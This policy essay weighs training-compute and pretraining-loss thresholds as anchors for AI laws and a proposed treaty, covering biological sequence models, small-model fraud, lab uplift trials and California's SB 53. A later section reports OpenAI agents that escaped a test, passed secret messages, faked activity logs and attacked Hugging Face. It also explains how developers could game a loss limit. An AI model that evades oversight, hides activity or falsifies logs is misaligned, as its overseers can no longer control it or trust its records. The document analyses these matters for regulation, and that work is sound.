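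Some evidence suggests that the faster fall in loss in 2026 is not purely an artefact. Ivanov found, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous material correlated strongly across open-weight models, so the choice of code mattered little for those models. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Its speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

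For a treaty, it matters more that abilities did not speed up at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index of general ability has a break in early 2026. An earlier acceleration in ability came while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures around late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

 

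On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation for the mismatch between loss and ability. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Steady progress in ability could then have come first from longer reasoning and later from better pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

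### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December with his own company's loss curve. He agrees that companies need shared measures for pacing AI development, but sees three drawbacks in using the loss as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index of general ability:

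| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ability index, though their losses were almost the same. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator who ranked the OpenAI models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 12 points lower than o3.

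The table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss is more able. Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models also supports him. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an internal model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher ability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

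Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to separate the progress that came with lower loss from the progress that did not. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress did not depend on a lower loss.

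If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since developers under a cap would put all their effort into post-training. As with compute, the close fit is partly due to the wide range of model sizes, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

### Could developers get around a limit on loss?

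The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change a model's loss by altering the training mix or the format of the evaluation. Under a limit based on loss, they would want a higher loss, which is easy to achieve. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it can still be arbitrarily capable.

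A less conspicuous trick would be to move a tenth of the model's probability onto nonsense tokens and discard those tokens when the model runs. Every correct token would have 90% of its former probability, which adds 0.105 to the loss. A model's measured loss would rise from 0.76 to 0.865, for example, but the model would work just as well. An inspector who examined the model would probably notice such a crude change but might miss a subtler one.

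A compute limit is harder to game than a loss limit, because training with less compute weakens a model, while a developer may be able to meet a loss limit without giving up any capability. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they call a loss limit good but weaker than other proposals for slowing development.

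Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their tokenisers split text differently. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second figure is close to the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) raises the same objection about vocabulary size.

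This problem is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is not hard and that the company had made no specific proposal yet. Finding a common text is harder. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. A shared limit would require text that no developer had trained on and that someone kept secret from all of them.

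The third drawback is that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds and can teach a model to cheat. A compute limit that counts all training would give companies less reason to make this shift, because it would restrict both stages.

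### Tests of named hazards

The most direct test would plot scores on biological, cyber or AI-research evaluations against loss or compute and report how well a line fits. Very few researchers have published such a test. Ivanov's regression predicts a general index instead, as do most of the studies that use compute.

The closest evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which compared many models' general ability with their scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The two were strongly correlated, but answering a multiple-choice question about a pathogen is much easier than producing one.

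Pimpale and colleagues came closer to practical skills by forecasting scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then predicted its benchmark score from that rating. Their forecasts therefore don't estimate how much danger a given number of FLOP brings.

Even if OpenAI published hazard scores for all 13 of its models, they would not settle the question. If the correlation between loss and a cyber score were 0.8, the 95% interval with so few models would run from about 0.45 to 0.94, which covers both a weak relation and a very strong one. Loss and cyber scores also both change over time, which by itself produces some correlation.

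A model's loss probably reveals more about some dangerous abilities than others. An automated AI researcher would have to predict OpenAI's code as part of its work, so the loss on that code may reveal more about a model's ability to do AI research than about its abilities in biology. But reinforcement learning also adds a great deal to programming ability that the loss does not measure. A low loss on broad text suggests wide knowledge, but filtering the training data can remove what is relevant to biological weapons, and a model's knowledge does not give its user laboratory skills. O’Shei would rather test what models do in isolated environments, because the loss measures compression and cannot predict how an agent will behave once it has access to real systems.

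Loss predicts broad ability reasonably well among models with similar post-training, but poorly when their post-training differs. There is almost no direct evidence that it predicts specific dangerous abilities. That inference rests on the general expectation that a more able model will be better at most things, including harmful ones. This expectation may be enough to justify a ban aimed at superintelligence, because the danger there comes from breadth of ability. Defending the same limit as protection against biological weapons or cyberattacks requires evidence about those specific abilities.

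## Which hazards come from models far below the limits?

Some models that worry experts on biological weapons and fraud took far less compute to train than a frontier chatbot. They include models that work with proteins or genomes instead of text, and small language models that run on a laptop. The more harm these models can do, the less a limit on training compute protects people.

### Models trained on proteins and genomes

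A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so developers can train a model to fill in missing letters, much as a language model predicts words. Researchers use these models to design medicines and vaccines, but the same models might also help someone make a biological weapon.

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 model works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. Given part of this information, it proposes the rest. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) reports that ESM3 generated a new fluorescent protein. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, generates DNA sequences as long as a small genome. The institute's article *Evo 2*, published a year after the model's release, calls the design of an 11-gene genome for a virus that infects bacteria a proof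 of concept for more complex designs.

| Model | Works with | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | 150 million | About 10^21 |
| ESM3, smallest version | Proteins | 1.4 billion | About 1.5 × 10^22 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2, largest version | Genomes | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 |

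The figure for ESM2-150M comes from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), which estimated it in two ways and got nearly the same answer. The figure for the smallest ESM3 assumes that it was trained on as many tokens as the largest. The figure for Evo 2 is six times its parameter count multiplied by the 9.3 trillion nucleotides reported in *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025).

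The two largest models exceed the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit similar runs unless its technical body authorised them as safe. A run the size of the smallest ESM3 would need inspectors' approval. Nobody would have to report a run the size of ESM2-150M, which 16 H100s could finish in less than a day at the speed the drafters assume.

Compute is also a weaker guide to ability in biology than in language. Larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems than smaller ones. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, concludes that the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest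 biology-specific runs used about a hundredth as much as frontier runs.

Filtering the training data can make a biological model less dangerous without changing its FLOP count, as it can for language models. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the Evo 2 team left pathogens that infect humans out of the training data. This protection may not last, because the model's parameters are public and Epoch AI warns that further training can restore an ability that developers filtered out.

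### A lower threshold for biology

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for other models. The higher threshold would have missed every model in the table. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

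A lower threshold for biological models accounts for their reaching the top of their field with less compute, but it still misses small models, because 10^23 FLOP is about a hundred times the compute used to train ESM2-150M. Epoch AI has also found that the largest specialised tools, which predict particular properties of proteins, use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models.

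A regulator would need a threshold below 10^21 FLOP to cover a model like ESM2-150M. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 12 days at the speed the drafters assume. Universities build most of the published models in biology, so the rule would mainly burden academic research. A reporting requirement might be tolerable at that level, since a laboratory could fill in a form, but a ban would stop a lot of ordinary medical research to prevent misuse that depends more on data than on compute.

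### Fraud and disinformation on a few chips

Small language models pose a different problem, because people can use them for crimes that need persuasive text, voices or images. *Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, estimated the compute for four kinds of campaign, each based on real events:

- an email fraud that cost a company more than $46 million in 2015
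- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum
- telephone scams that use cloned voices
- the mass production of fake nude images.

Puri measured how many operations open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters need to produce a piece of text or speech, or an image. He then simulated each campaign many times, varying its scale and the size of the model, and widened the resulting compute ranges tenfold in both directions. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip that sells second-hand, would provide more compute than the upper estimate for every campaign, and would cost thousands of dollars in total.

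He compared these campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI. The table adds an estimate for the disinformation campaign, calculated from the study's figures at two operations per model parameter for each token written.

| Work | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening email for a company of 1,000 people, 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
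| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| **Disinformation campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts** | **10^16 to 6 × 10^17** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Under the study's own parameters, the disinformation campaign takes more compute than transcribing the calls or screening the email, which contradicts its claim that every ordinary workload takes more than every campaign. The policy conclusion still holds because the ranges overlap. A cap low enough to block the smallest version of the campaign would also block the protein research, the recommendation system and most of the driving.

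These totals are for running models, which a training limit does not restrict. One H100 running at 10% of its peak speed, the rate assumed earlier for generating text, could write all the posts in the largest version of the campaign in under two hours. Training the models would often be legal too. A developer can train a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens without exceeding 10^24 FLOP, and many such models are already available to download.

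The study is less informative about how much harm the campaigns would do. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry them out. He cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. But a model's ability to write 65,000 posts does not show that the posts would change votes, and the influence of the original Brexit accounts is uncertain. In the email simulation, the attacker already has access to company accounts, so the simulation does not show that a small model can break into a network.

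A compute limit can still reduce harms that grow with scale. Puri gives mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones as examples. For these, limiting the number of chips people can use without supervision would help more than limiting training.

### How far small open models trail the frontier

Small models keep acquiring abilities that once required large ones, partly through distillation. Puri analyzed leaderboard results for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

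If that rate held, a model with a tenth of another's parameters would match it about a year later. A 30-billion-parameter model would trail a one-trillion-parameter model by about 18 months, and a 7-billion-parameter model by a little over two years. These estimates are rough. The best model on the leaderboard scored just 52%, so the data are weak evidence about harder tasks, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned small models to the tests. The trend also tracks parameter count rather than training compute.

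A direct comparison gives a shorter lag. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model nearly matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond's science questions about eight months after GPT-4o came out. The lag is probably longer for tasks with many steps, where the inexpensive models Yang and colleagues tested were furthest behind Claude Opus 5.5.

While the frontier keeps moving, small models stay behind it, which gives companies and governments some time to prepare for each new ability before small models have it. If a treaty halted frontier development, small models could keep catching up until they reached the frontier. Restrictions on research would slow them down, but anyone planning for misuse under a long halt should expect small models to become about as capable as today's large ones on at least some tasks.

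### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Access to a capable model does not by itself enable someone to cause harm. The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled virus production without using a dangerous virus.

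The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
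| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did get further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all the data, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate modestly or raised it substantially. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

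So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

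AI helped novices much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

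One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires practical skill that text cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis credited 56 participants in the AI group with getting this step right, but only 29 of them started the practical stage with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

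Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. This does not show how much better novices would do today, because some of those who chose the wrong plan might have failed at the practical stage anyway. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials about every six months because newer models make earlier results outdated. It also recommends pilot studies with experts.

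Experts matter because they already have the practical skill that novices lack and can make better use of specialised biological models. The trial tested only the large general models of mid-2025. Its result is therefore reassuring about the small language models of that time, which were mostly less capable, but it provides almost no evidence about specialised models such as ESM3 and Evo 2.

Small improvements could also add up over a long project. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven stages and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If a model made success at each of those four stages 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all four would rise almost fourfold. The trial gives little support to this reasoning, since its pooled estimate for completing all three core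 tasks was a factor of only 1.3. Both the choice of stages and the size of the improvement are matters of judgement.

### Can a treaty leave these hazards to other laws?

Defenders of a compute limit can answer that a treaty against superintelligence does not have to prevent every harm from AI, just as a speed limit does not have to prevent drunk driving. Bommasani and colleagues support this principle, recommending that lawmakers state the outcome they want and design a threshold to fit it. By that standard, a small model that writes fraudulent emails is not a false negative for the MIRI draft, because the draft is not meant to stop such models.

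Fraud and disinformation can do serious damage, but societies can recover from them and correct their rules afterwards. Fraud is illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, and banks, email providers and social networks can block it without knowing how much compute a model took to train. *Small models, big threats* considers several other remedies, including tests of what models can do, software that detects cloned voices, and public education. Each has weaknesses, but none requires a government to control ordinary computers.

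The answer is weaker for biology, where a single success could kill a great many people across several countries. Other laws could in principle cover this hazard. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, which helps regardless of the model a customer used. The 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) called for standards for such checks and told agencies that fund biological research to require their use. But the next president could revoke the order, and it applied to only one country.

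European law also has a gap. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, because the Commission's guidelines reserve general-purpose status for models that generate language, images or video. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as systemic risks. The paper mistakenly attributes the largest ESM3's training compute to the smallest version, which anyone can download. By the estimate above, the smallest version would also fall below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

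Developers have not filled these gaps voluntarily. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2% of the models in its database, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Many of the models without documented safeguards may be harmless, so the figure does not measure danger, but it shows that a treaty cannot assume developers have already dealt with the problem.

The MIRI draft could help here with little extra work. Its inspectors would already see the code and data for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and drafters could tell them to also look for dangerous biological data. That would cover models the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B, but not ones the size of ESM2-150M. It would also broaden the treaty to biology, where states that agree about superintelligence might have different views.

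The answer fails completely if a model below the limit can automate AI research, because preventing that is part of the treaty's purpose. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it substantially helps to build another such model. Small models still do badly on long tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, but they have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, two of the skills that AI research needs most.

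Biology also shows how far specialisation can reduce the compute a field requires, since its largest models used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier language models. If the same were true of AI research, a specialised model trained at the MIRI limit could match a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because designing a protein is a narrow task, while an AI researcher has to read papers, write code, plan experiments and interpret results. A model that can do all of that may need nearly as much general training as a frontier model.

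## What have compute thresholds in existing laws caught and missed?

Laws that use compute thresholds are too new to have much of a record. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers models above 10^26 FLOP, took effect in 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP only since August. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But one serious incident has already tested the California law, and researchers have forecast how many models the thresholds will cover.

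### A hack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they used a software flaw to reach the internet, left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

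The threshold he meant is one of harm, not compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving a model above 10^26 FLOP:

| Reportable incident | Does the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, the harm was far smaller |
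| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The fourth kind requires no harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking a hacking test, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not cover faking logs to mislead OpenAI, and that agents that hide an attack from their developer do show an increased risk of catastrophe. The state apparently read the law more narrowly. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

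Officials did not need to know how much compute the models were trained with, because on their reading the hack was not reportable even if the models were far above 10^26 FLOP. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is too high. The threshold determines only which models the reporting duty covers, and the legislature had defined that duty too narrowly.

The law also concentrates on models that developers release. Developers must produce a transparency report when they make a new model available to others. For internal use, large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could bypass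 another company's security and expose its confidential information, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be covered even if nobody was hurt.

### Models that fall below the line

If McCandlish's account of Anthropic's 2026 models is right, most of them fall below SB 53's compute threshold for frontier models, although some of them advanced the frontier.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the law once it starts training a single model above 10^26 FLOP, but the law requires transparency and incident reports only for its models above that threshold. The company could release a more capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP without having to produce either report. The law encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving models below the threshold.

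Its whistleblower protection is broader. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer may report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, whatever its training compute. This part of the law uses compute only to identify the company, so it covers a small but dangerous model if the developer has also trained a large one, but not if the developer has trained only small models.

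Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, because developers rarely publish their training compute. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Anthropic and other companies publish safety assessments of their models anyway. The public may therefore still see an assessment of a model below the compute threshold, but only if the company chooses to publish one.

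### What California's review recommends

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the official announcement, lists the main ones:

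- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

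These proposals address the failures in the Hugging Face case more directly than a lower compute threshold would. Testing during development would cover models before release, and broader incident reporting could cover an escape that injures nobody. The proposals would also reverse part of the compromise that produced SB 53. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in 2025 by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

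Baseline standards for "all" companies would also reach capable models below 10^26 FLOP. But SB 53 was meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and a standard strict enough for OpenAI could be excessive for a start-up with a small speech model. Unless legislators made the duties very light, they would have to exempt some developers, and would still need a way to decide which ones. They may have to decide soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

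SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend any changes needed to keep "frontier model" meaning a model at the frontier of AI development. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria. The list does not include how closely a definition tracks danger, so the department could keep a threshold that is convenient but misses important models.

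*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days before the recommendations, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, governments check the claims, and later laws can use what both have learned. The report says California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law did poorly in its first year, because the state learned about the law's most important case from a voluntary disclosure.

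### How many models will the thresholds catch?

For false positives, the best evidence is a forecast. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models will have exceeded each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
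| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Their method starts from the total computation available for AI and divides it among models:

1. They project that the total will grow by about 4.1× a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4× from an analysis of chip supply and 6.3× from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the first.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
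3. They assume that the largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, and draw random models of each size until the compute runs out.

The result depends largely on the proportions in the last step. In the past, models ten times as large received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total. Each of these models also takes about ten times as much compute, so the number of models in each tenfold range of compute stays roughly constant. If that number is 15 a year, about 15 new models a year exceed the threshold when the largest run is ten times the threshold, and about 30 do when it is a hundred times the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore catches more new models every year as the largest runs grow, even if the number of developers at the very top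 does not change.

Reaching the median forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold would take about three new models a month from April 2025. It is hard to check whether developers are keeping that pace, because any count relies on outsiders' estimates of compute. McCandlish's disclosure casts some doubt on the forecast for 10^26, which needs nearly two new models a month. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest runs would keep growing along with the total supply of computation. If a leading company could make most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026, developers may be spending more of the new supply on other things. This would affect the 10^25 forecast less, since a model can use well under 10^26 FLOP and still count.

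The forecast could also be too low or too high for other reasons. It uses a database of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones, and it does not count companies that modify somebody else's model, though they may have duties of their own. But some models above 10^25 will never be subject to European law, for instance because their developers release them only in China.

Whether a large count means many false positives depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to select the ten or twenty most advanced models for examination, as Erben and colleagues recommend, 165 is far too many. But if it is meant to find models above a fixed level of danger, later models that cross it may deserve more scrutiny than the first. If algorithms improve by only 3× a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods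 of 2023, the year of GPT-4. The 2028 model could be much more dangerous than GPT-4 even if it is unremarkable for its time.

### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine relative thresholds, which depend on the largest training run so far. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25, and a new record of 10^27 would raise it to 10^26. They forecast that this rule would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35, which a regulator could use to plan its staffing.

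A relative threshold keeps the workload stable, but a model can drop out of the law because a competitor trained something bigger, even though the model is no safer. A single enormous run could exempt almost everyone else. If some company has already trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the relative threshold is now 10^26, and it misses the same Claude models that California's fixed threshold does. Developers would also have to know the size of the largest run to work out their own duties, and the company that trained it may not want to tell them.

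### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants federal rules to cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The technical reason, based on McCandlish's disclosure, is that a higher threshold misses models at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for federal legislation more generally by citing the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control over AI.

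On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much. He argued that the rules would therefore apply to less capable systems, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

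Sacks's hundredfold gap may be right for the very largest models, but it overstates how far leading models in general are above the proposed threshold. McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than ten times above it, if they exceed it at all. Even Vladimir Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable 5 is only thirty times the threshold.

His concern about small firms is better founded. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The burden on such a company depends on how the law defines a large developer and what it requires. It can be small, as it is under SB 53. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less must publish a report that gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The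 risk-management plan and the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to larger companies. Mandatory independent testing, which California's review recommends, would cost a small firm much more.

At 10^26, the law already misses some of the models it was written to cover. On the evidence about compute, 10^25 is the better threshold for requiring companies to report, provided that the expensive requirements depend on a company's size or on what its model can do. Anthropic could gain from rules that its smaller competitors find expensive, but a lower threshold would also bring more of its own models under the law.

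### What a treaty can learn from these laws

Mistakes in these laws do fairly little harm and are much easier to undo than mistakes in a training ban. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI published the information that California missed as a result, and within about four months the state had proposals for a stricter law. A company that the law covers unnecessarily loses some time and money.

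Kumar and Manning forecast about 135 new models above 10^25 FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028. A ban at that level would have prevented all of them, and the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would have prevented more. Many of these models would probably have been useful and harmless, though a defender of the ban can answer that the harm from one superintelligent model among them would outweigh the benefits of the rest.

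A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run to date, would not work well under a treaty that stopped all larger runs. The largest run would never change, so the threshold would not fall as algorithms improved.

The lesson about definitions does apply to the treaty. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the model shows worrying abilities, and California's experience suggests that officials may read such a power narrowly. The treaty should say explicitly that a model escaping from a test or hiding activity from its developer is enough to justify a pause, even if nobody has been harmed.

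The California law also collects little evidence about whether smaller models are harmless, as a ban requires them to be. Developers do not have to report incidents involving smaller models, so a lack of reports would not show that these models are safe.

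## Could another measure anchor a ban better?

Training compute misses some dangerous models and catches many harmless ones, but replacing it makes sense only if another measure does better. Researchers have not agreed on a better one. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that some researchers want well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would combine them with measures more closely tied to risk. He adds that statistics on how people use a released model could track risk better than compute does, but are hard to collect.

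A ban needs a measure that can be known before the model exists, that a rival state can check, that tracks danger closely, and that developers can't easily game. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, gave California a similar list for domestic law, asking for definitions that track risk, resist circumvention, are clear and can change. A treaty also needs foreign inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply.

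### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A treaty could forbid any model that scores above a set level on tests of hacking, biological weapons work or AI research. Such a rule would ban a small distilled model with dangerous abilities and allow a large harmless one. But a developer would have to at least partly train a model to find out whether it was illegal, and nobody can yet verify that every copy of an illegal model has been deleted.

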